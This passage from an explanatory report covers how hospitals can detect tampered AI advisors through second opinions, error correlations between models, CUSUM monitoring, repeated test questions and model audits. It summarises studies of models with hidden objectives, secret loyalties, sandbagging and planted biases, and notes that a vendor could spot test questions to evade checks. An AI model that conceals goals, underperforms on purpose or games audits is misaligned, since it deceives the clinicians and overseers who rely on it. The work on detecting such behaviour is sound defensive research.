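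This would keep the notebook from revealing the bias. At first, the doctor who chooses each blood thinner equally often sees 30 disagreements in favor of B and 18 against. Suppose that after two years of the advisor's recommendations, the doctor also chooses B for 45 patients out of 100. The notebook would then show about 25 disagreements in each direction, as it would with an honest advisor. The advisor is as biased as before, but the doctor now shares its bias and can no longer detect it by comparing their choices. A notebook filled in before the hospital bought the advisor would still show the difference.

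## When does a second opinion expose corrupted advice?

If a doctor has come to share the advisor's bias, a colleague who has never used the advisor could still notice it. A second opinion helps more when it is independent, meaning that the second reviewer doesn't tend to miss the same things as the first. Nearly all the evidence concerns ordinary mistakes by doctors and language models, and none of the studies below tested second opinions against an advisor that someone had tampered with.

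### What independence is worth

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of corrupted recommendations. If their misses are independent, both miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, they catch only 72%. The formula is

share caught by at least one = 1 − [m² + r × m × (1 − m)],

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. Here that gives 1 − [0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24] = 0.72. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair catches 60%.

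Reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the corrupted items are obvious and each of two reviewers catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 25%. Each reviewer catches 60% overall, but together they catch 72%, the same as if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. They catch nearly all the obvious items but only 44% of the subtle ones.

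A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly questions 5% of sound advice, independently of the other, together they wrongly question almost 10% of it.

Software engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

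Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt an AI, by having clinicians and the model diagnose the same cases separately. In their hypothetical example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

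Such an audit needs a very large number of cases. Even an independent pair would pass the suggested test only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000, and few hospitals could check 20,000 diagnoses. Controlling what each reviewer sees is a more practical way to protect independence.

### Second opinions from people

Specialists often change a diagnosis. Van Such and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, studied 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis matched the original for 12% of them, refined it for 66% and was distinctly different for 21%.

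The study's patients were not typical, and Naessens, one of the researchers, warns in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed study says* that first diagnoses won't be wrong 20% of the time at ordinary visits. The specialists probably also had more test results, and the study treated their conclusions as correct, so it doesn't show how often an equally informed colleague would catch a mistake. According to the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, second opinions that patients arrange themselves change the diagnosis in about 13% to 15% of cases.

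Double reading, in which two radiologists interpret the same images, is closer to the calculation above. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies and found that double reading generally raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In a study of breast MRI, one reader detected 80% of cancers and two detected 91%. Independent readers would have reached 96%, so the formula implies that their misses correlated at about 0.3. In a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, the detection rate rose from 33% to 46%, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. Both estimates assume that the readers are equally good and that a cancer counts as detected if either one flags it.

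In the X-ray study, false alarms also rose, from 8% to 13%. The pair's d′ was about 1.0, hardly better than a single reader's, so the second radiologist mostly made the pair more willing to object. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that in Dutch breast screening, a second reader found about 8 more cancers per 10,000 screens and caused about 60 more women to be called back for tests. A third reader can settle disagreements, which cut errors by 37% in another chest X-ray study in Geijer and Geijer's review.

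### Hiding the first opinion

A second reviewer who has seen the first opinion is less independent. Elmore and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). According to Physician's Weekly, 149 specialists in diagnosing skin biopsies made 5,322 interpretations, some of them after seeing another doctor's diagnosis. Their diagnoses shifted toward the earlier one, whether it was more severe or milder.

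Seeing an earlier diagnosis drew some dermatopathologists away from a correct answer. The effect was similar among those who had said earlier diagnoses didn't influence them at all. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' advice to hide the first opinion from anyone giving a second, although most of the specialists preferred to see it.

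Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found a smaller effect in the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. In these screening centers a disagreement sent the case to further readers, so when seeing the first decision kept the second reader from disagreeing, nobody else examined the case. But the study did not assign centers at random, and hiding the decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found.

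A doctor who wants a colleague's opinion on an AI's recommendation should describe the patient without mentioning the recommendation. A colleague who is asked "The advisor suggests product B, does that seem right?" may approve B because it is suitable, even if they would have chosen another drug.

### When both doctors use the same advisor

Hiding the first doctor's decision from a colleague doesn't help if the colleague then asks the same AI advisor. Suppose two doctors each catch 60% of the advisor's errors when they judge for themselves, but accept its answer without checking half the time. Each now catches 30%. Together they catch 51% if their misses are independent, and fewer if they tend to miss the same errors. One doctor who always judged the case without the advisor would catch 60%. When both doctors miss an error, the patient's record still shows that two doctors agreed.

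The advisor can also influence a colleague's opinion even when the colleague doesn't open it. If both doctors have picked up its bias toward product B, their blind second opinions will also favor product B. A doctor at a hospital without the advisor would be a better choice. Similarly, the Dutch police could dispute the Birmingham report because they had their own knowledge of the Amsterdam match.

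Asking the same advisor from a colleague's account can still expose corruption that affects only one user, such as a planted memory.

### Do people use second opinions well?

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to judge whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for each review and got 15 right. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another worker's answer. Those who did followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their accuracy didn't change significantly.

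When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, people accepted its wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. At those rates, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. A hospital wouldn't keep an advisor that bad, and with a better one, people who reacted this way would make more mistakes overall. Second opinions could still be worthwhile if accepting bad advice did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

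Some of the 516 participants in the second experiment were told that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no significant difference, but the answers really came from the same human workers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a second AI would perform.

In a third experiment, 336 participants saw a second opinion only if they requested it. Only 34% of one group and 39% of another ever did. In the first group, those who made requests did so for 50.6% of the AI's wrong answers and 46.5% of its right answers. In the second, the figures were 43.1% and 37.5%. The difference could be chance, and even if it is real, these participants were poor at telling which answers needed checking.

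One encouraging result was that people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who couldn't request any. The people who requested opinions didn't reject significantly more of its right answers. But this comparison rests on 31 people who had chosen to ask.

Doctors may be better at knowing when they need help than people paid small amounts to sort movie reviews. But most of the physicians who made a harmful decision in the neurocritical care trial reported nothing unusual about the AI, so they would have had no obvious reason to ask for a second opinion.

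### Asking another company's model

A second language model costs much less than a second doctor, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

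The overlap remains large in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average error correlation of 0.46 between 15 models on a mix of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. Choosing a model from another company helped only a little, since the correlation on the mix was 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them, close to the 0.5 in the calculation above.

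*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, which is more like reviewing advice than answering questions is. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A less capable model may therefore be a more independent reviewer, but it will also make more mistakes.

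The most relevant figure for intelligence analysts may come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that three companies' models made when forecasting events. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

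Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 30 small models on estimation tasks correlated at 0.59, so together the models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%.

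Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real medical cases, most with X-rays or scans. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of them chose the same wrong option. The paper's conclusion that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion" goes too far, because the cases were picked in the expectation that AI systems would fail them, and any two systems had the same pass-or-fail result on an average of 74% of cases, compared with 67% if their failures had been independent.

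People and models seem to overlap less in their mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left out the correct diagnosis, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. A doctor who can get only a few human second opinions should probably save them for cases where two models disagree. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something needs a closer look, while agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

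### What another model would expose

These correlations describe ordinary errors. If tampering affects only one company's product, another company's model could still expose it, even when the two models make many of the same ordinary mistakes.

| Cause of the corrupted advice | Would another company's model expose it? |
|---|---|
| **Someone changed the advisor's system prompt** | Probably, because the other model wouldn't have the new instructions |
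| **Someone fine-tuned the model on bad examples** | Probably, unless both products use that model |
| **A web page planted a false memory in the user's account** | Probably |
| **A document contains hidden instructions** | Perhaps not, if the user gives both models the document |
| **Someone planted false articles in public training data** | Perhaps not, because both companies may have trained on them |
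| **The vendor released a faulty update** | Probably |
| **New research has made the advice out of date** | Perhaps not, if both models learned from the older research |

The second opinion has to come from a model outside the advisor's software, because a vendor's built-in second-opinion button may send the same system prompt to both models. The user should also ask the second model the original question instead of pasting in the advisor's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, an AI that saw a physician's diagnoses first was far more likely to repeat all of them.

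A second opinion is least likely to expose corrupted advice when both advisors learned from the same data. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted their medical misinformation in a public dataset that any developer can use. If two companies train on the same false articles, their models may give the same bad advice, and a doctor who consults both will be more confident in it. A guideline, or a specialist who learned the subject from other sources, would be a better check.

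As with the doctor's notebook, a single disagreement between the two models about product B means little. Repeated disagreements in the same direction are a reason to investigate, but they don't show which model someone has tampered with.

### Which cases should get a second opinion?

Reviewing everything takes a lot of time. Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that double reading a third of all imaging studies took 20% to 25% of working hours in the Norwegian departments concerned. At the earlier rate of 20 recommendations per doctor and five minutes per check, a hospital with 100 doctors would need about 21 of them to check full-time.

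Professionals can save time by requesting second opinions only on cases that worry them. In Geijer and Geijer's review, second readers made important changes to the reports on 9% of chest scans and 14% of abdominal scans that the first radiologist had chosen for review. In a separate random review of 11,222 cases, 2.7% of reports needed changing. The studies used different definitions, but radiologists probably recognize many of the difficult cases.

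Corrupted advice can also occur in easy cases, though. Amoei and colleagues want reviewers to look for warning signs, such as unsupported citations or unusual patients, instead of checking a fixed share of cases. That is sensible for ordinary errors, but an advisor would show none of those signs if it recommended product B to typical patients and cited sound evidence.

A better rule is to review every recommendation that could cause serious, irreversible harm, plus a random sample of the rest. The high-stakes reviews should happen before anyone acts on the advice, so that they can protect the patient, but the random reviews can happen later. The pathology laboratory described in *Analysis of the three-year work of a digital pathomorphological laboratory* rechecks a random 2% of the previous day's cases, using reviewers who took no part in the original diagnosis.

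If 5% of the invented hospital's recommendations were high-stakes, reviewing those and a random 2% of the others would take a little under 700 minutes a day, or about one and a half doctors' working time. If one recommendation in 1,000 were corrupted, the random sample would include a corrupted one about every five weeks, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them would find one about every two months. That is too slow to protect most patients, but it gives the hospital some chance of discovering a problem that nobody suspects. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid the high-stakes cases, but can't predict which of the others the hospital will check.

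## What can pooled records and repeated tests reveal?

In the invented hospital, random reviews would find a corrupted recommendation about once every two months. The hospital can learn more from the same work by counting the results together. It can pool its doctors' records to see whether errors are becoming more common, and repeat test questions to see whether the AI advisor's answers have changed. Most of the evidence on pooled records comes from monitoring human doctors and older medical software that nobody had tampered with. Research on auditing models does cover deliberate tampering, but only tampering that researchers introduced themselves, in models that no professionals used.

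### Why one doctor's experience is too small

Suppose 5% of an advisor's recommendations are wrong, and a bad update raises this to 8%. To detect the rise, a doctor needs verified outcomes, which are later results that show whether a piece of advice was right. The number needed is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For 5% and 8%, the answer is about 380.

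Much advice is never clearly shown to be right or wrong. If one recommendation in ten is, the doctor needs about 3,800 consultations to notice the higher error rate, which takes ten months at 20 a day. By then the advisor would have made about 114 more wrong recommendations than at the old rate, and the doctor would have had to record every outcome.

Corruption that affects only some cases is much harder to find this way. Suppose it affects 1% of cases and raises the error rate there from 5% to 50%. The overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.45%, and detecting that rise would take about 15,000 verified outcomes by the formula. Someone who looked only at the affected cases would need five. Two or more errors in five cases would occur 2.3% of the time if the error rate were still 5%, and 81% of the time if it were 50%.

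| | Verified outcomes needed | Total consultations, if one in ten is verified | Time for one doctor | Time for 100 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors rise from 5% to 8% everywhere** | 380 | 3,800 | 10 months | 2 working days |
| **Errors rise to 50% in 1% of cases, reviewer counts all cases** | 15,000 | 150,000 | 34 years | 15 weeks |
| **Errors rise to 50% in 1% of cases, reviewer counts only those cases** | 5 | 5,000 | 14 months | 2 to 3 working days |

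The times exclude the wait for outcomes, which may last months. Even so, the difference between the last two rows is very large and due entirely to knowing where to look.

A hospital that doesn't know which cases might be affected can still divide its cases into groups and check each group. With 100 groups of equal size, the two-in-five rule would produce about two false alarms, so the hospital needs a stricter rule, such as flagging any group with five or more errors in 12 verified outcomes. That keeps the chance of any false alarm below 2% and gives an 81% chance of catching the affected group. It requires 1,200 verified outcomes in total instead of 15,000. This works only if one of the groups matches the affected cases. If the hospital sorts its cases by disease and the corruption affects everyone over eighty, each group will contain a few bad recommendations and no group will stand out.

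The tilt toward product B would never appear in a count of errors, because B is a suitable drug. But the hospital can count how often each drug is recommended without waiting for outcomes. By the same formula, it takes about 105 blood thinner recommendations to detect a rise in B's share from a third to 45%. One doctor would still need a year to collect that many, but 100 doctors would need less than three working days.

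### Watching the record as it grows

A hospital won't know in advance when an update is going to go wrong, so it has to keep checking. If it tests each month's results separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Statisticians met this problem in arms factories during the Second World War. One of the methods that came out of that work is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. For a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, it works like this:

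1. The score starts at zero.
2. After each wrong recommendation, the hospital adds 0.47. An error is 1.6 times as likely at the higher error rate (8% divided by 5%), and 0.47 is the natural logarithm of 1.6.
3. After each correct one, it subtracts 0.032, because correct advice is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. If the score falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero.
5. If the score reaches a threshold chosen beforehand, the hospital investigates.

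One error raises the score from zero to 0.47, and about 15 correct recommendations in a row bring it back. The score tends to climb only when more than about 6.4% of recommendations are wrong. It resets to zero whenever it would go negative. Otherwise, years of good advice would push it far below zero, and a new problem would have to raise it back up before anybody noticed.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. At a threshold of 3, the chart would take about 280 verified outcomes on average to signal the rise to 8%, and would give a false alarm about once in 3,000 outcomes if nothing had changed. At a threshold of 5, it would take about 530 outcomes to signal the rise, and would give a false alarm about once in 27,000. A hospital that verifies 200 outcomes a day would therefore detect the rise in about three days at the higher threshold, with a false alarm about every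 four and a half months.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a closely related test to two British medical scandals. Between 1984 and 1995, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The test could have raised an alarm there after a 1991 register of heart surgery was published. The second scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. The test could have flagged the deaths in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whom the researchers compared him with. The police arrested him in 1998, so an alarm in 1997 would have been almost useless.

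Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) write in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was only "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985, because nobody had usable data on death rates by family doctor. By then he had killed about 64 people. An AI advisor that harms patients only rarely could also do a lot of damage before the deaths formed a visible pattern, which is a good reason to monitor its recommendations as well as patient outcomes.

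Pooled records also produce convincing false alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a trial of CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained the deaths. An AI advisor could similarly look dangerous if doctors consulted it mainly about their sickest patients.

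English health regulators later ran this kind of monitoring on a huge scale. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system with about 1,200 types of patient at 160 hospital organizations, which makes nearly 200,000 possible charts. Each new result changes the score by

δ × (z − δ/2),

where z is how far deaths exceeded the expected number, in standard deviations, and δ is the size of problem the regulator wants to detect. The regulator set δ at 2. Two results in a row with a z of 2.5 would each add 3 to the score, taking it past the usual alert threshold of 3 and then the alarm threshold of 5. With so many charts, the regulator needed a stricter rule than this, and ended up with about 30 alerts a quarter. It received 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008 and, after checking for quirks in the data, took up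 42 with the hospitals.

One of the hospitals, Mid Staffordshire, had been setting off alerts since mid-2007. Its managers repeatedly blamed the way staff coded the data. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many failures. The managers' explanation was plausible because most alerts do have an innocent cause. A vendor whose AI advisor set off an alert could give a similar explanation.

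Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish between comparing a hospital with its own past and comparing it with other hospitals. If an AI advisor has favored product B since it was installed, comparing its recommendations with its past ones won't reveal the bias, but comparing them with those at hospitals that use another advisor would. If every hospital uses the same advisor and an update biases it, only a comparison with the past will reveal the change, because the hospitals will all look alike.

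### What the record must contain

A hospital's ordinary records show which drug a patient received and perhaps what happened next. They don't usually show what an AI advisor recommended, so they can't separate its errors from the doctor's. A useful record of AI advice has at least five parts, along with a note of what kind of case it was:

| What the hospital records | What nobody can find out without it |
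|---|---|
| **Version of the model and system prompt, with the date** | Whether the advice changed after an update |
| **The advice itself** | Whether the advisor or the doctor made the error |
| **The doctor's decision** | Whether the advice affected the patient |
| **The verified outcome, if there is one** | Whether the advice was right |
| **Who benefits from the recommendation** | Whether the advice favors someone's interest |

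A vendor that refuses to share its system prompt could instead supply a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The hospital would then know when the prompt had changed, but not how, and it would have to trust the vendor to compute the hash honestly.

The last row is the least familiar and may be the most useful, because it shows the hospital where to look. Practice Fusion's alert, for example, increased prescriptions only of the opioids it was designed to promote. If a hospital records who makes each recommended drug, it can add up all the recommendations that favor one company. A tilt too small to detect among blood thinners alone might then be visible across ten kinds of drug. The hospital would still need to rule out innocent reasons, such as the company having better drugs.

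People can record outcomes and still misinterpret them. The physicians who treated fictitious patients saw the result of every treatment they gave, yet still believed a misleading label because following it determined which results they saw. A pooled record helps if it includes similar patients whose doctors rejected the advice or had no advisor. But doctors don't reject advice at random, so those patients may differ in ways the record doesn't show.

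The hospital also has to keep the record long enough. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum of six months, which could end before the hospital learns a patient's outcome and is much shorter than the almost three years that the Practice Fusion alert ran.

### Asking the same questions again

Patient outcomes take time to appear, but a hospital can test the advisor in an afternoon. It writes a fixed set of questions, perhaps covering 200 invented patients, and saves the advisor's answers. After each update, it asks the same questions again and compares the answers. The main weakness of outcome records is that they can change because the patients did, and this test avoids that by keeping the patients the same.

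The hospital should ask the advisor each question several times. Some questions should have one right answer, to catch errors. Others should have several acceptable answers, to show whether the advisor's choices among them have changed. The hospital should repeat the whole test at regular intervals, because vendors don't announce every update.

The hospital needs to keep the test questions private, or the vendor could tune the advisor to them. This is hard because the questions pass through the vendor's computers whenever the hospital asks them. Sending them from ordinary staff accounts, mixed in with real work, makes them harder to recognize.

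Software can run far more paired questions than a doctor could. Testing 50 pairs of drug names, at about 130 answers per pair, would take 6,500 answers. With a 5% false alarm rate, two or three pairs would look suspicious even if none of the advice were corrupted, so the hospital would have to retest those pairs with new questions before accusing anyone.

Some vendors offer version pinning, which keeps a customer on one dated version of a model until the customer chooses to switch. This lets a hospital test a new version before any doctor relies on it. However, the old version won't reflect a new trial that overturns last year's advice. Pinning also covers only the model, so someone can still change the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Grok incident of May 2025 was one of three that year in which a modified system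 prompt reached the chatbot's users.

Customers mostly have to trust the vendor that a pinned version of a model has stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to check. They send the model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply, which can shift even when the visible answer doesn't. In tests on small models, the method could detect changes as slight as one step of further training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for asking the model 100 short multiple-choice questions every hour.

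For more than four months, the team checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, and none at the 19 run by OpenAI. The team had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. One of those two added that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Many could have been harmless, such as a switch to new hardware, which the method can't distinguish from a planted instruction. A hospital would therefore best use it to decide when to rerun the fuller set of questions. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on a large model marketplace provided. A doctor who uses a finished advisor through a web page would normally not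 have that access.

Where the probabilities aren't available, *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares samples of the model's text from different times. This method can detect a change of model and some subtle prompt injections. The paper also proposes community-run observatories, where developers would collect and share a model's answers. That would spare each hospital the cost of its own monitoring, but an observatory would miss a change that a vendor made to only one hospital's system prompt.

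### Why a selective change can escape

Averages can hide large changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied software that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto taken before and after Covid-19 arrived. The pandemic changed the patients, but the software's average score across the 14 conditions hardly moved. A method that examined both the images and the software's outputs did detect the change, though with a delay.

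Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients to see what the method could detect. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. With samples of 4,000 X-rays, which a small clinic might need months to take, the method detected a 40% increase in male patients. With samples of 500, it didn't detect any increase they tried.

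Scores for individual conditions were more likely than averages to reveal a change, which fits the calculation with five outcomes and 15,000. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* likewise used control charts to detect a switch from adults' X-rays to children's. Both studies concern drift in the data the software receives. Monitoring the patients would not detect a line that a vendor planted in the system prompt, because the patients would not have changed.

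A fixed set of questions can miss a selective change because none of the questions touches it. If the corruption affects one case in 100, a random set of 200 questions has a 13% chance of containing no affected cases. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is 82%. Even if the set contains one affected case, a wrong answer lowers the overall score by only half a percentage point.

Adding more questions helps less against deliberate concealment, because a vendor could recognize the test questions and have the advisor answer them honestly. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could evade their checks this way, though it would risk its reputation by doing so.

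The hospital can make evasion harder by replacing some of the test questions each month with recent real ones, after removing anything that identifies a patient. It should keep the rest unchanged so it can compare results over time. It should also test most heavily where someone would profit from altering the advice, which means expensive drugs with close competitors. An intelligence agency might instead concentrate on the countries most likely to want to influence it.

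### Looking inside the model

Tests from outside can only sample an advisor's behavior. An auditor with inside access can also examine the model's weights, its internal activity as it answers, or its training data. Marks and colleagues (2025) organized an exercise in which some researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and others tried to find that objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examine a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but questioning the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

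Later audits are less encouraging about how much inside access helps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring too much to users or being secretly loyal to a country. They trained the models not to confess, and had an AI investigator examine each one and make ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied prompts, without access to the model's internals. Tools that did use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on easier models. On harder models, they often made the investigator do worse, sometimes because it couldn't tell useful evidence from noise.

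Better tools can quickly improve these results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an improved tool for pushing a model's internal activity toward honesty. On two groups of the *AuditBench* models, the investigator found the hidden behavior about 83% to 91% of the time with the new tool, compared with 42% to 44% without it. An older tool of the same kind had lowered the rate to 35% to 39%. These models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found such models easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behavior.

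All 56 models had something to find, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a sound one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute had inside access and 160 working hours to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities during tests. The team classified one model correctly, missing one of the two that were underperforming and wrongly accusing all three that weren't. When they could also train the models, they got two of the five right, no better than tossing a coin.

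Hiding an ability is different from giving slanted advice, and the models' builders had deliberately made the sound ones look suspicious, which a vendor has less reason to do. But five models are enough to show that skilled auditors with plenty of access can be badly wrong, and a hospital that dropped its advisor after every such accusation would lose sound advisors.

The experiment closest to a doctor's situation is by Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*. They planted biases in 163 versions of a small model that answers medical questions. Some versions tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, others to treat young patients aggressively, and others to give Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then tried to identify the biases. It did best on race, worse on gender and worst on age.

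The auditor was more successful when the model's written reasoning mentioned the patient's group as a reason for the answer. But this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, as it mostly did in the Mount Sinai study. Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor ten examples of the biased answers at the start. A hospital would first have to find such examples, which may be the hardest part. The results also depended on how the researchers had trained each version, so success rates from models built for research may not carry over to a real vendor's advisor.

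Knowing what to look for matters in audits as much as in outcome records. Lamerton and Roger audited models that secretly favored one person. When auditors tested the models from the outside, they found nothing unless they already knew who that person was, but checking the training data revealed the tampering.

A hospital can't do most of this itself. It would have to persuade the vendor, and perhaps the developer of the underlying model, to let an independent auditor in. The auditor should start with the simplest material, which is the system prompt, the record of who changed it, and the vendor's contracts with companies that profit from the advice. Those documents wouldn't expose an outsider who had poisoned the training data, but anyone who read Practice Fusion's contracts could have learned about the payments without examining the software.

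## Do reporting and dissent channels turn a suspicion into a correction?

The drug company lawyer who raised concerns about the Practice Fusion alert did not stop it. A suspicion leads to a corrected AI advisor only if someone voices it, someone records it and connects it with similar reports, and someone with authority acts on it. Most of the evidence on how organizations handle these steps comes from disputes about foreign policy, engineering and medical harm, and it doesn't show how they would handle a report that an AI advisor gives corrupted advice.

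### Where suspicions get lost

Suppose that 49 doctors in a hospital noticed something unusual about its AI advisor and two suspected steering, the same numbers as in the neurocritical care trial. If half of them told somebody, and half of those conversations led to a written record, the hospital would have about 12 reports of something odd. There would be a 44% chance that at least one report mentioned steering.

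The 12 reports help only if someone reads them together. One doctor might tell the IT desk, another the pharmacy and a third the vendor. Each recipient would then have a single strange answer and could reasonably close the case. Even a company that receives all the complaints can miss the connection, as Anthropic at first did with the bugs in Claude.

Linked reports can still fail if they all go to unreceptive managers, as the alerts about Mid Staffordshire did.

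### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department has a formal channel, which grew out of the Vietnam War, for diplomats to send disagreements straight to its leaders. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, in February 1971 the department gave officers the right to submit dissenting statements, and in April 1972 it formally created the channel. Between those dates, staff at the consulate in Dhaka used the new right to ask Washington to intervene against the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh. Their message won support inside the department but did not change the policy.

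The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the channel's rules as of that year. Authors can send a message without anyone's approval. The secretary of state's policy planning staff passes it to the secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledges it within two working days, and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Supervisors may not hold a message against its author in a performance evaluation, and the inspector general investigates complaints of reprisal.

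These rules help people voice and record a disagreement, but they don't oblige anyone to settle it. Berndt and Holzer write that messages often feed into policy reviews, but Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders can't check the claim because the recent messages are classified. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of channels at six agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public successes. In one, a 2013 message about overlapping authority for Afghanistan and Pakistan led the department to reassess how it organized that work. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, doesn't recall a formal reply to his memo and learned only much later that officials had seen some merit in it.

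Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's dissent channel between 1972 and 2017. Former officials told POGO that the number might be this low because people can disagree in less formal ways. Fear is another likely reason. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Australia, for using the channel. Purcell had been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador stayed in office for another three years.

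The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026) still tells staff that they may use the dissent channel "without fear of pressure or penalty", in a passage that dates from 2006. Recent accounts are less reassuring. In 2025, staff used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting congressional inquiries, but one signer called it apparently fruitless, and another said that the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed. According to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarizes a New York Times report, training for new staff no longer mentions the channel.

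Much of this criticism comes from the diplomats' union and its members, who were also fighting layoffs. In Axios' *Dangerously low* (2025), the department replies that Secretary Marco Rubio "values candid insights". The department doesn't publish how many messages it receives, so it's hard to tell whether diplomats have stopped using the channel.

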